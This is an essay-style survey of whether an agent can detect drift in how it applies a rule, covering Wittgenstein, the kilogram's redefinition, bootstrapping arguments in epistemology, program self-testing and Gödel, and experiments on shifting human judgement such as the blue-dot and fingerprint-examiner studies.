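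In §142 Wittgenstein describes a shopkeeper who puts a lump of cheese on a balance and sets the price by its weight. This practice would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no reason. The shopkeeper relies on cheese generally keeping its size, but he isn't asserting this when he says that a piece weighs 300 grams. A speaker relies on other people's agreement in much the same way.

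Part VI of Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* applies this thought to rules. People hardly ever dispute whether two things are the same colour or two rods the same length, and Wittgenstein calls this peaceful agreement the characteristic surrounding of the word "same". They also hardly ever dispute whether somebody has followed a rule. He says that 25 × 25 = 625 is justified by the fact that people with a certain training normally get 625, but the equation is not a claim about what people get. He describes it as an empirical proposition hardened into a rule, which we use to judge people's results. Someone who gets 615 has miscalculated, and so has a whole class that gets 615.

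It is harder to say what would follow if *everybody* always got a different answer. In the second part of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the objection that twice two would still be four even if everyone believed it was five. He asks what it would be like for everyone to believe that. He can imagine people with a different calculus, or with a technique that we wouldn't call calculating. But he doubts that we could call what they do wrong, and compares the question with asking whether a coronation is wrong.

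How widely people can be mistaken seems to depend on how much else they get right. Everyone could be wrong about the 528th digit of π because they agreed on how to add, divide and sum a series, and Ferguson could use these methods to convince them. If a mistake ran through all our arithmetic, we would have no agreed methods left to convince one another. We would also have less reason to call it a mistake, since people who had always calculated that way may simply have been following a different rule.

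In a 1980 book on Wittgenstein's philosophy of mathematics, Wright interpreted him as giving agreement a larger role. On this reading, Wittgenstein rejects the idea that understanding a word means grasping a pattern that requires "certain determinate verdicts in so far unconsidered cases". Using a word correctly makes sense only by reference to the agreement that the community could reach, and the community has no further authority to answer to. People can still be wrong about what they believe today, since they could have agreed on Ferguson's digits in 1873 if they had checked. But the reading does rule out a mistake that the community would never recognise, however carefully it checked.

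McDowell and Wright's Wittgenstein can both say that Shanks's digit was wrong from the start, but they explain it differently. For Wright's Wittgenstein, the digit was wrong because competent people who checked it would agree to reject it, while McDowell would say that the error explains their agreement. He thinks the order of explanation matters outside mathematics too. If nothing settles whether "boulder" applies to an object until we give our verdict, it is hard to see what settles whether there is a boulder at the bottom of an unexplored ocean trench. Yet we ordinarily think there either is or isn't one, whether or not anyone looks. McDowell concludes that Wright's interpretation makes this ordinary idea of objectivity untenable.

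The remarks on measurement fit McDowell's view better, because they treat agreement as necessary for stating a result, not as what the result is about. Wright could point to the coronation passage, where Wittgenstein declines to say that people who all calculated differently would be wrong. Even if McDowell is right, his view gives a community no new way to find its mistakes, because the community can only check again as it would have anyway.

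However, the dispute affects what an examiner should make of a colleague's agreement. If McDowell is right, the agreement is evidence that she has marked correctly, but weak evidence if both learned the mark scheme from the same misleading sample script. On Wright's interpretation, correct marking consists partly in the agreement they could reach, so she would need to ask whether they would still agree after further checking.

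### The kilogram in the safe

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a small cylinder of platinum and iridium, the international prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in a safe near Paris with six official copies. Any other one-kilogram weight might turn out to be too heavy or too light, but the prototype couldn't be wrong, because its mass was one kilogram by definition, whatever happened to it.

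In §50 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein said of the standard metre in Paris that we can state neither that it is one metre long nor that it isn't. Kripke disagreed in his 1970 lectures, arguing that the bar would have had a different length if heated. Something similar seems to have happened to the cylinder that serves as the kilogram prototype, or to its copies. When the BIPM compared them between 1988 and 1992, the copies had gained an average of about 50 micrograms relative to the prototype over a century, roughly the weight of a fingerprint. The caption of a BIPM photograph titled *the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IMAGE)* reads, "No one really knows why."

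A balance measures only the difference between two masses. If a copy has gained 50 micrograms relative to the prototype, the copy may have gained 50, the prototype may have lost 50, or the copy may have gained 80 and the prototype 30. Because the prototype defined the kilogram, metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, wrote on the certificates that the copies had gained mass. They had decided how to describe the difference without discovering which piece of metal had changed.

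The copies tended to move the same way, but that wasn't enough reason to trust them. They were made of the same alloy and kept in the same safe, so one cause could have affected them all, like the darkness in Boghossian's field. A change common to the prototype and all its copies wouldn't have shown up, just as observers who drift together go on agreeing. When the BIPM compared the seven cylinders again before the redefinition, the differences had changed by only about 1 microgram on average since the previous comparison. This was reassuring, but the comparison would have given the same result if all seven had changed by the same amount.

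Before that last comparison, the BIPM cleaned and washed the prototype, which removed about 17 micrograms. This did not change the unit, because metrologists had by then specified that the kilogram was the mass of the prototype just after cleaning and washing. Like the examiners with their diagrams, they had settled a case that the original wording left open.

On 20 May 2019 metrologists stopped using the cylinder to define the kilogram and instead fixed the numerical value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. A laboratory can now realise the kilogram with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that depends on the constant, or by working out the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the number of atoms in it. The prototype's mass now has to be measured like any other object's, so it could turn out not to be one kilogram,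 which the old definition ruled out.

Stock, Ziane and colleagues (2026) report the third comparison of these methods. Ten institutes took part, seven with balances and three with silicon spheres. Their results don't yet agree well enough for each institute to rely on its own, so for now they all use a consensus value based on the last three comparisons. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*, from 1 March 2026 laboratories must subtract 12 micrograms from any value they traced to the prototype. The standard uncertainty is 20 micrograms, so the prototype may be slightly lighter than a kilogram or exactly one kilogram. This doesn't show whether the prototype changed before 1989, because nobody had measured it against the Planck constant in 1889.

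In practice, the new standard is less precise than the old one. In a 2022 poster, the BIPM gave a typical calibration uncertainty of 5 micrograms relative to the prototype but 21 relative to the consensus value. The institutes attach an uncertainty to their consensus and have just revised it by 5 micrograms, so they don't treat it as correct by definition. All ten could be wrong in the same direction. But if their results had differed by whole grams, it would have been hard to say they were measuring the kilogram, which is Wittgenstein's point about constancy.

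On the view McDowell attacks, a community is to its members roughly what the prototype was to its copies. Each copy could be wrong by comparison with the prototype, as each of Summerfield's speakers can be wrong by comparison with the rest, but nothing could count as the prototype or the community being wrong. The analogy is only partial. Metrologists could replace the prototype because they had found something else to measure it against. If we all came to suspect that our use of "+" had drifted, we could turn to proofs and calculators, but we would have to apply or interpret these too, and Kripke's sceptic can ask what we mean by "the Planck constant" as easily as what we mean by "plus". The prototype also owed its authority to an international conference, whereas no conference ever decided that the sum of 68 and 57 is whatever most people say it is.

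## What can a self-check establish?

Suppose that something other than an agent's own verdicts settles what its rule requires, as a physical constant has defined the kilogram since 2019. That could be a basic fact about the agent, a custom it grew up with or something else. The agent's answers are then right or wrong, and it wants to find out which, using only its own judgement, memory, records and instruments.

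### Using a faculty to test itself

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Both an honest man and a liar would say yes. Reid was concerned with our own faculties, and the same problem arises if we use reasoning to show that reasoning is reliable.

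Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how we could show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it gives us mostly true beliefs in the situations we normally meet. The simplest way is to look at its track record. You look out of the window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. I check, and there is. We do the same for a large sample of beliefs, find that 97% of them are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. But I checked your belief by looking out of the window myself, so the check also relied on perception. Using a camera wouldn't avoid this, because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

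Alston calls this argument epistemically circular. Its conclusion isn't among its premises, which are about goldfinches and the like, but we can consider ourselves entitled to those premises only if we already take perception to be reliable, at least in practice. He finds it plausible that any otherwise good argument for the reliability of memory, introspection or reasoning will likewise rely on that same faculty somewhere. An examiner who rechecks fifty old scripts and agrees with all fifty marks has a track record of this kind, since she used her own judgement to decide that the marks were right.

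Alston thinks such arguments can still justify their conclusions. Suppose I am justified in believing there is a goldfinch outside as long as it looks that way to me and I have no reason to distrust my eyes. I don't first need a justified belief that my eyes are reliable. My premises are then justified, and I can infer from them by ordinary induction that my eyes are reliable. Someone might object that looking isn't enough without a justified belief that looking is reliable. Alston replies that we could then ask why looking and that belief are enough together without a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. If we have to stop somewhere, he sees no reason not to stop at the first step and accept that looking is enough.

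Alston does think the circularity makes the argument useless for some purposes. It can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts perception, because they will doubt the premises too. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia quotes, he adds that a crystal-ball gazer could argue in the same way. If crystal balls are reliable, she can establish this by gazing into one. Alston says this kind of argument offers us "a stone instead of bread", because it doesn't help us distinguish the sources we can trust from those we can't.

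If Alston is right, an agent's check on itself can justify its confidence, but only if its judgement was already reliable. An agent with good judgement and one with bad judgement can run the same check and get the same reassuring result, like the two prisoners with their diaries.

### The driver and her petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of such a check in 2000. He was attacking reliabilism, which on a simple version is the view that a belief is justified just in case a reliable process produced it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out the example step by step. A driver called Roxanne goes by her car's petrol gauge. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never looked into this and has no reason to believe that it is or that it isn't. One morning she looks at the gauge and reasons as follows:

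1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the reading matches the contents of the tank.

According to reliabilism, Roxanne's belief in step 1 is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her belief in step 2 is justified because she got it from the gauge, which is also reliable. Step 3 follows from the other two. The next day the gauge reads "half", and she reasons in the same way. After a month she has recorded thirty matches and no mismatches, and she infers by induction that the gauge is reliable. A reliabilist seems to have no objection to any of this, although Roxanne has never checked the tank.

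Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. The induction can't be its only flaw, because Titelbaum describes a version without induction. If Roxanne knew in advance that her gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could conclude after reading it once that it was always right.

A dipstick might have shown her that the tank was a quarter full on a day when the gauge read "half". Because she used only the gauge, she would have recorded thirty matches even if it had read a little too high every day, so repeating the reading did not independently check the gauge's accuracy.

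Titelbaum objects that she is running what he calls a "no-lose investigation". Before she starts, she has no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She can work out that her readings will give her that justification if it is reliable, and that they will never justify her in believing that it is unreliable. Titelbaum thinks a correct theory of justification wouldn't allow this, because evidence can support a claim only if it could have counted against that claim.

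He gives the example of a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if the rumour is true, and otherwise to invent some convincing ones. The jester tells stories that happen to be true. It would be absurd to say that the king is now justified in believing the rumour, since he knew beforehand that he would hear stories like these.

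Before running a self-check, an agent can apply Titelbaum's idea by asking what result would show that it had been misapplying its rule. If it can't think of one, it can skip the check. But even a check that could have shown a misapplication may detect only some kinds of mistake.

### Easy knowledge

According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem in Vogel's example arises for reliabilism and for any other theory that lets us learn things from a source before we know the source is reliable. On such a theory, we can use what we learned from the source to conclude that it is reliable, which seems too easy. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge.

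Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives the example of a colour vision test. He has no idea whether his colour vision is reliable, so he asks someone to stand across the room and hold up coloured cards. One card looks red to him, so he concludes that it is red, and therefore that his colour vision worked. He does the same with the other cards and decides that his colour vision is reliable, though he hasn't checked the cards' colours in any other way.

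McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, discusses a version of the problem that doesn't involve a series of tests. A boy wants a red table, and worries that the one in the shop may be a white table under red lights. His father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and so it isn't a white table under red lights. This is unlikely to reassure the boy. McBride builds on a suggestion by Martin Davies that such reasoning can't settle the boy's question.

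We could rule out bootstrapping by requiring that we know a source is reliable before we learn anything from it. Roxanne then couldn't use the dipstick until she knew that dipsticks are reliable, and to find that out she would need another source, which she must also have checked. She would soon run out of sources. The ancient sceptics knew a version of this difficulty as the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve concludes that we have to put up with bootstrapping, because any theory that rules it out leads to scepticism.

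Crispin Wright thinks that we are entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise we couldn't inquire into anything. As Titelbaum explains, this deals with the case of Roxanne, because a petrol gauge isn't a fundamental source and she would need evidence before she could trust it. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Wright seems to show only that trusting our senses is sensible in practice, which a sceptic can accept. Likewise, an agent may have to trust its memory of a rule, but that isn't evidence that its memory is reliable.

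Other philosophers think bootstrapping is faulty only as a way to persuade people, because it won't convince anyone who doubts the gauge. This doesn't explain Roxanne's case very well, since nobody in the story doubts the gauge and her method still seems bad.

A reply based on the work of Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick fits Roxanne's case better. They held that a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. Roxanne would probably have believed that her gauge was reliable even if it had been slightly wrong every day, so by this condition she doesn't know that it is reliable. Most philosophers reject the condition as a general account of knowledge, partly because it also excludes some ordinary knowledge gained by induction. But it still describes well what an agent wants from a check, which is a belief that it wouldn't have formed if it had been going wrong.

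Vogel proposed that nobody can justify believing that a rule is reliable by applying that rule, and Jonathan Weisberg proposed a related restriction on reasoning. Cohen thinks Vogel applies his ban too late in the argument. If Roxanne may conclude that her gauge has been right thirty times out of thirty, it seems arbitrary to stop her from concluding that it is reliable. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that Weisberg's restriction is too sweeping and that fairly modest limits on this kind of reasoning would be enough.

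Cohen's own solution is that bootstrapping has no faulty step but achieves nothing. If he may infer that a card is red from the fact that it looks red, he can do the same for a card he hasn't seen yet. He supposes that the next card will look red, infers that it will be red, and concludes that if it looks red, it is red. So before he sees any cards, he already has as much reason to trust his colour vision as the test will give him. This explains why the test seems pointless, but it also means he can have a reason to trust his eyes before he has ever used them. Cohen admits that this reason seems to come from nowhere.

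These philosophers disagree about how we come to be justified in trusting anything. But on most of their views, Roxanne has no better reason to trust her gauge at the end of the month than at the start.

Cohen concedes that his test could have gone badly, because the cards might have seemed to change colour while he was looking at them. Since they didn't, he has learned a little about his colour vision. But if red things always looked green to him, the test would have gone just as smoothly. The self-check could therefore have revealed unstable judgements, but not consistently wrong ones.

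### Going over the same cases again

We can calculate how much an agent learns from this kind of test. Suppose a clerk has to accept or reject each of 40,000 forms. She has misunderstood one clause of the rule, so she always gives the wrong answer on 5% of the forms. She understands how the rule applies to the rest, but she slips on 5% of them, at random and independently on each pass through the pile. The table shows the average results of two passes.

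| | Forms she misreads | Other forms | All forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forms | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong on a single pass | 2,000 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| Right on both passes | 0 | 34,295 | 34,295 |
| Wrong on both passes | 2,000 | 95 | 2,095 |
| Different answers on the two passes | 0 | 3,610 | 3,610 |

On one pass, she gets all 2,000 misread forms wrong and slips on 5% of the other 38,000, which is 1,900. That makes 3,900 mistakes, or 9.75% of the 40,000 forms.

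On the second pass she again slips on 1,900 of the other forms, but she will have slipped on only 5% of these, or 95 forms, the first time too. The rule has only two answers, so when she is wrong both times she gives the same answer. Her two passes therefore agree on 34,295 forms that she got right and 2,095 that she got wrong, a total of 36,390. This means 5.8% of the answers on which she agrees with herself are wrong.

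So the second pass is worth doing. It identified 3,610 forms on which she must have made a mistake on one pass or the other, and she can look at these more carefully. The answers on which both passes agree are more reliable than those of a single pass. But the second pass hardly helped with the clause she misunderstood, which caused about half of her mistakes on a single pass and 95% of the mistakes that remain among the answers on which both passes agree.

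She could go through the pile several times and take the majority answer for each form. With three passes she would be wrong on 5.69% of the forms, and with five on 5.11%. More passes remove more of her slips and bring the error rate closer to 5%, but never below it, because she gives the same wrong answer to the misread forms every time.

Her agreement with herself also doesn't tell her how many misreadings there are. Her two passes agree on about 91% of the forms, but a colleague who understood every clause and slipped on 4.7% of all the forms would agree with himself just as often. Only about one in four hundred of the answers on which his passes agreed would be wrong, compared with about one in seventeen of hers, and neither of them could tell from the 91% which error rate was theirs.

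If the clerk went through the forms a hundred times, she would change her answer at least once on nearly all the forms she understands, but never on the 2,000 she misreads. She could then suspect that she had misread the forms on which her answer never changed. But this works only because we assumed that she never slips on the misread forms. If she also slipped on those 5% of the time, and so got them right by accident, her answers would change equally often on all the forms, and she couldn't tell from them which ones she had misread.

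The calculation also assumes that her slips are independent. If she remembers on the second pass what she decided on the first, she may repeat it, which would make her passes agree more often without making them more accurate. She would do better to wait a few weeks, or to shuffle the forms and cover her earlier answers.

### Comparing answers to different questions

When the clerk answers the same questions a second time, a misreading is likely to produce the same answers. If her rule connects the answers to different questions, she may be able to do better by checking those answers against each other. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld 1994, first presented in 1990) makes this idea precise for programs and shows how to test one without already knowing the right answers.

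Suppose we want a program to treble whole numbers of up to six digits. To keep the range finite, we do all our arithmetic as an odometer would, keeping only the last six digits of any result. If we treble two numbers and add the results, we get the same number as if we had added first and trebled afterwards. So we can choose two inputs x and y at random, run the program on x, on y and on x + y, and check whether

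f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Suppose the program has a fault that adds 1 to its answer whenever the last two digits of the input are 04 or less, which affects 5% of inputs. Given 1,203, it returns 3,610 instead of 3,609, however often we run it. But we can tell that something is wrong if we test it with 1,203 and 40. It returns 3,610 and 120, which add up to 3,730, but it returns 3,729 for 1,243, the sum of the two inputs. About 14% of randomly chosen pairs would expose this fault, so thirty such tests would have only about a 1% chance of missing it. This improves on the clerk's second pass because it finds a systematic mistake.

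But a program that multiplied every number by five would pass all our tests too, because 5x + 5y = 5(x + y). The tests can show that a program follows some additive rule, meaning one that satisfies the equation for every x and y, but not that it follows the rule we wanted.

There is a theorem about how much a good result shows. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, compare two quantities. One is the probability that a program fails the test on a random pair. The other is its distance from the nearest additive rule, which is the proportion of inputs on which the two give different answers. The theorem says that for every program f there is an additive rule g such that

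proportion of inputs on which f and g differ ≤ 9/2 × probability that f fails a random test.

*Linearity Testing*, a set of lecture notes, states this for functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, and adds that a different proof removes the factor of 9/2 in that case. The bound with 9/2 also holds for our odometer arithmetic. If a program fails 1% of random tests, it differs from some additive rule on at most 4.5% of inputs. If it fails more than two tests in nine, the bound is greater than 1 and gives no information, since no proportion can exceed 1.

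In practice we have to estimate how often the program would fail a random test. Suppose it passes 1,000 in a row. If its true failure rate were 0.3% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. If it is, the program agrees with some additive rule on more than 98.6% of inputs.

We need one value from outside to find out which additive rule this is. In odometer arithmetic, every additive rule multiplies by a fixed number, since its value for 5, for example, is its value for 1 added up five times. If a teacher tells us that the answer for 1 should be 3, the rule we want must be multiplying by 3. To check whether the program's rule also takes 1 to 3, we can choose a random number r and subtract the program's answer for r from its answer for r + 1. The faulty program gives a difference of 3 for 98% of the numbers we could choose. Running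 the program on 1 would be less reliable, because 1 may be one of the inputs it gets wrong, and our faulty program does return 4 for it.

The teacher has to choose her example well. If she told us only that the answer for 500,000 should be 500,000, we couldn't tell trebling from multiplying by five. Three times 500,000 is 1,500,000 and five times 500,000 is 2,500,000, and the odometer shows both as 500,000 because it drops the first digit. For functions on strings of bits, one value generally isn't enough, and we may need as many values as there are bits in the string.

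We can use the same trick to correct the program's mistakes. To triple 1,203, we choose a random r and subtract the program's answer for r from its answer for 1,203 + r. Each input is random on its own, so the chance that the fault affects either of them is at most 10%. If we repeat this with eleven different choices of r and take the majority answer, we will be wrong at most about three times in ten thousand. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that we can make both the test and the correction as reliable as we like. The error rate of the clerk's majority vote could never fall below 5%, because she asked the same question each time.

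An examiner can sometimes use the first half of this method. If her mark scheme says that handwriting doesn't matter, she can mark some scripts, have them typed, and mark the typed copies some weeks later, mixed in with others. If the two sets of marks regularly differ, she may have found a bias that she would have missed by rereading the originals. But few mark schemes connect their cases as tightly as addition does, so she usually can't work out the right mark for a script from her other marks.

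Even for programs, the test can miss rare mistakes. Suppose a program trebles every number except 271,828. Each test uses three inputs, so the chance that any of 1,000 tests will use that number is at most 0.3%. A function like quus, which gives the wrong answer for every number above a small limit, would soon fail on random inputs from the whole range. But Kripke's sceptic could instead propose a function that deviates on only a handful of inputs, or only on numbers with more than six digits. We can't solve this by drawing inputs from all the whole numbers, because there is no way to make each of them equally likely to be drawn.

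The person who runs the test also has to add and compare numbers correctly. She doesn't need to know how to treble, so unlike Roxanne, she isn't trusting what she is testing. But if she checked her own addition this way, Alston's circularity would return.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which people sometimes take to show that no system can verify itself, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. According to a rough statement of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, if a system F is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, the consistency of F can't be proved in F.

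The theorem applies only if F is consistent, because every statement has a proof in an inconsistent system, including the statement that the system is consistent. F must also contain enough arithmetic for us to express claims about its proofs as claims about numbers, and slightly more than Gödel's first theorem requires. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* also restricts the theorem to axiomatizable theories, roughly those whose axioms a mechanical procedure could recognise. "Consistency" here means a particular arithmetical sentence, which logicians construct in a standard way to express that no proof in F ends in a contradiction.

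Gödel showed that a consistent system like F cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof wouldn't reassure someone who doubted F anyway, because an inconsistent system can also prove its own consistency. Relying on it would be like asking a man whether he is honest, to use Reid's example. A stronger system may be able to prove that F is consistent, but anyone who doubts F will probably doubt the stronger system too.

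The theorem therefore concerns freedom from contradiction, and Wittgenstein's pupil doesn't contradict himself when he writes 1004. A formal system can also be consistent but wrong. If we add the axiom "F is inconsistent" to a consistent system F that satisfies the conditions, Gödel's theorem implies that the new system is consistent, even though its new axiom is false.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking particular applications of a rule. A computer can check a proof in F line by line, confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. For any correct proof in F, we can even prove in F that it is correct. But we can't prove in F that none of the infinitely many possible proofs ends in a contradiction.

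The argument from Gödel's theorem to the conclusion that an agent can't check its own consistency needs at least two further premises. One is that the agent's judgement works like a formal system that meets the theorem's conditions. The other is that the agent can't check whether it has applied a rule correctly unless it can prove that it will never contradict itself. The second seems plainly false. To find out whether she wrongly rejected a form, the clerk has to check whether she misread a clause. She doesn't need a proof that her rule book is free of contradictions, and Gödel's theorem gives her no reason to think that she can't detect a misreading.

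## How well do people notice that their own standards have moved?

An agent may be able to discover that it has misread a clause and still never do so. Researchers have studied how well people notice changes in their own standards, usually by giving them the same items twice without telling them, or by comparing their answers with answers set in advance. Both methods give the researchers a fixed record to check against, even if the participant's standard changes. The results therefore bear on whether people detect drift when an independent standard exists, but not on whether someone who has always lived alone could have such a standard.

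### Agreeing with oneself and with others

Intra-rater reliability is how closely a judge agrees with her own earlier judgements of the same items, and inter-rater reliability is how closely different judges agree with one another. Judgements can be reliable in either sense and still be wrong, as in the earlier examples of the clerk who misread a clause and the ten examiners with the blurred figure.

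Some agreement also comes from chance. If two examiners each pass 90% of scripts, picking them at random, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, which tests a scheme for coding how people and animals behave together, corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

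kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two examiners agree on 91% of scripts, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which is weak agreement on the scale used in that paper.

A judge who gives different answers when she judges the same cases again may have changed her standard, or she may just waver over borderline cases. If she is only wavering, she should change fails to passes about as often as passes to fails. If she has become more lenient, most of her changes will be from fail to pass.

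### The blue dots

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each. The students labelled each dot "blue" or "not blue". Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some of the 21 students whose answers the researchers analysed, that share stayed the same throughout. For the rest, it fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students used the word much as they had at the start.

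The researchers then tried to prevent the shift. In a second study, with 39 students, they said in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the boundary still moved. In a third, with 91 students, they asked some participants to do their best to give the same answer if a dot reappeared. They gave others the same instruction and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent participants.

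The boundary moved in both groups. The researchers' statistical model estimates how far each group's answers shifted over time, compared with those of students for whom blue dots stayed common. The estimates, which are coefficients on a logistic scale and not percentages of dots, were 22.0 for students with no special instruction, 27.8 for those asked to be consistent, and 15.3 for those who could also win the money. The money seems to have helped a little, while the instruction alone didn't help. But a small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, and a larger one might have done more.

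The effect extended beyond colours. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see more neutral faces as threatening. In the last study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the doubtful ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

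Levari and colleagues asked some of the students in the third study to stick to their first answers, and those students failed to do so. That was a mistake whatever "blue" means, because their first answers had become the standard. Without that instruction, a shift might not be a mistake. "Blue" may be relative in the way "tall" is, since a man of average height is tall among jockeys. Levari and colleagues say that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue. They also accept a similar shift for ripe fruit, since a shopper who can't find yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe.

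The researchers recorded the students' answers but didn't measure whether any student suspected that her boundary had moved. A student could have noticed the change and been unable to stop it. But those who could win money had a reason to correct any change they noticed, so most of them probably didn't notice it, or at least didn't notice how large it was.

The students also had only memory to rely on. If a student had kept a card in the colour at which she first drew the line, she could have compared each new dot with it. The experiments are good evidence that checking one's standards from memory is unreliable, even when one tries hard, but they don't test what people can do with records.

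### Why the boundary moves

People's standards may move even when nothing has become rarer. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026), twenty people played a game in which they struck approaching cubes with a blue or a green sword, whichever better matched the cube's stripe. Each player made about 840 choices in a sixteen-minute block. Between blocks, the researchers moved all the colours slightly towards blue or towards green, and the colour at which players switched swords moved about half as far. It also moved with ten new players when the researchers showed blue and green cubes equally often, and again when all the colours were shades of green. These players were matching colours at speed rather than naming them, so they may have cared less than Levari's students about what counts as blue.

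A common explanation for the shift is range-frequency theory, which says that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among the items they have seen recently. A dot from the middle of Levari's range is bluer than half of the dots at first. Once only 6% come from the blue end, the same dot is bluer than 94% of them, so it looks blue. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report later work by Levari that supports this. When he also widened the range of the rarer category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the shift shrank or disappeared.

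Albrecht and Spektor nevertheless doubt that the effect is universal. In studies of body size, people's judgements of women's bodies shifted when some sizes became rare, but their judgements of men's bodies didn't, a difference that a theory about ranks and ranges doesn't predict. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a changing mix of two categories. It erred in the opposite direction from Levari's students, recognising only 61% of the items in the rarer category. However, the network had learned from correctly labelled examples, whereas Levari's students got no feedback on their answers.

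If the theory is correct, an agent can't remove this kind of drift just by looking more carefully, because the other items affect how each one looks. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a short conference abstract, suggests that the shift affects how similar colours look as well as what people call them. Its two experiments replicated the shift in what people call blue. In a separate task, people rated how similar colours were without naming them, and the ratings changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. If so, a student who checked whether a dot was the same colour as those she used to call blue would be relying on a sense of similarity that had also shifted.

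The shift doesn't always occur. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical specialists to pick out abnormal white blood cells in photographs. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, neither group's standard moved significantly as long as nobody told them whether their answers were right. The researchers suggest that people may drift less when there is a clearer reference standard, and doctors agree more about which cells are abnormal than people do about where blue begins. Earlier face-matching studies had mixed results. But the share of abnormal cells fell much less than the share of blue dots had, and each comparison involved only 9 to 13 people, so the blood cell study could easily have missed a small shift.

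Telling people after each answer whether it was right can shift their standards in the opposite direction instead of keeping them steady. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed 51 people the same kind of dots, counting the bluer half of the range as blue. When blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in Levari's studies, but fewer with it. The specialists and novices who judged blood cells also became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when they had feedback, though the specialists less so.

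The researchers' explanation is that people can track how often they say "blue" and, if they get feedback, how often they are wrong. Without feedback, a person may notice that she is saying "blue" less often than before and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, she notices that most of her mistakes are now dots she wrongly called blue, because few blue dots are left to miss, and she becomes more cautious about saying it.

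The experiment fits this proposal about what people do but doesn't prove it. If the proposal is right, people drift partly *because* they are trying to be consistent. A person without feedback keeps the proportion of her "blue" answers steady and lets the colours she calls blue change. This would also explain why asking for consistency helped so little, and it suggests that an outside check can push a standard past where it started. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines 62 results from tasks in which people search for a target, likewise found that feedback enlarged the shifts towards caution.

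### Fingerprint examiners seven months later

Unlike Levari's students, who had no special training and no agreed standard for "blue", fingerprint examiners have years of training, and researchers can test them on pairs of prints whose true source is known. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs from the first test. A pair consisted of one print of the kind left at crime scenes and one taken from a known person. The researchers chose difficult pairs and didn't tell the examiners that the pairs were repeats.

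The fingerprint examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger, and 90.1% of their decisions that two prints came from different fingers. When their answers changed, they mostly changed to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer.

Little of this inconsistency looks like drift. Before comparing two prints, an examiner has to decide whether the one from the crime scene is clear enough to identify anybody. When examiners saw the same print twice during the first test, usually about a week apart, they gave the same answer 92.2% of the time. After seven months they did so 89.7% of the time, so most of the inconsistency was already there within days. In the 1,403 cases where an examiner judged a print's clarity in both tests, examiners switched to accepting the print as clear enough 85 times and to rejecting it 59 times. This suggests at most a slight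 shift towards leniency, along with a lot of indecision over borderline prints.

The examiners had some idea of where they were unreliable. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or medium, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. An examiner could reasonably use her difficulty ratings to choose which cases to recheck. But the ratings didn't predict which of her wrong exclusions (judgments that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers) she would repeat.

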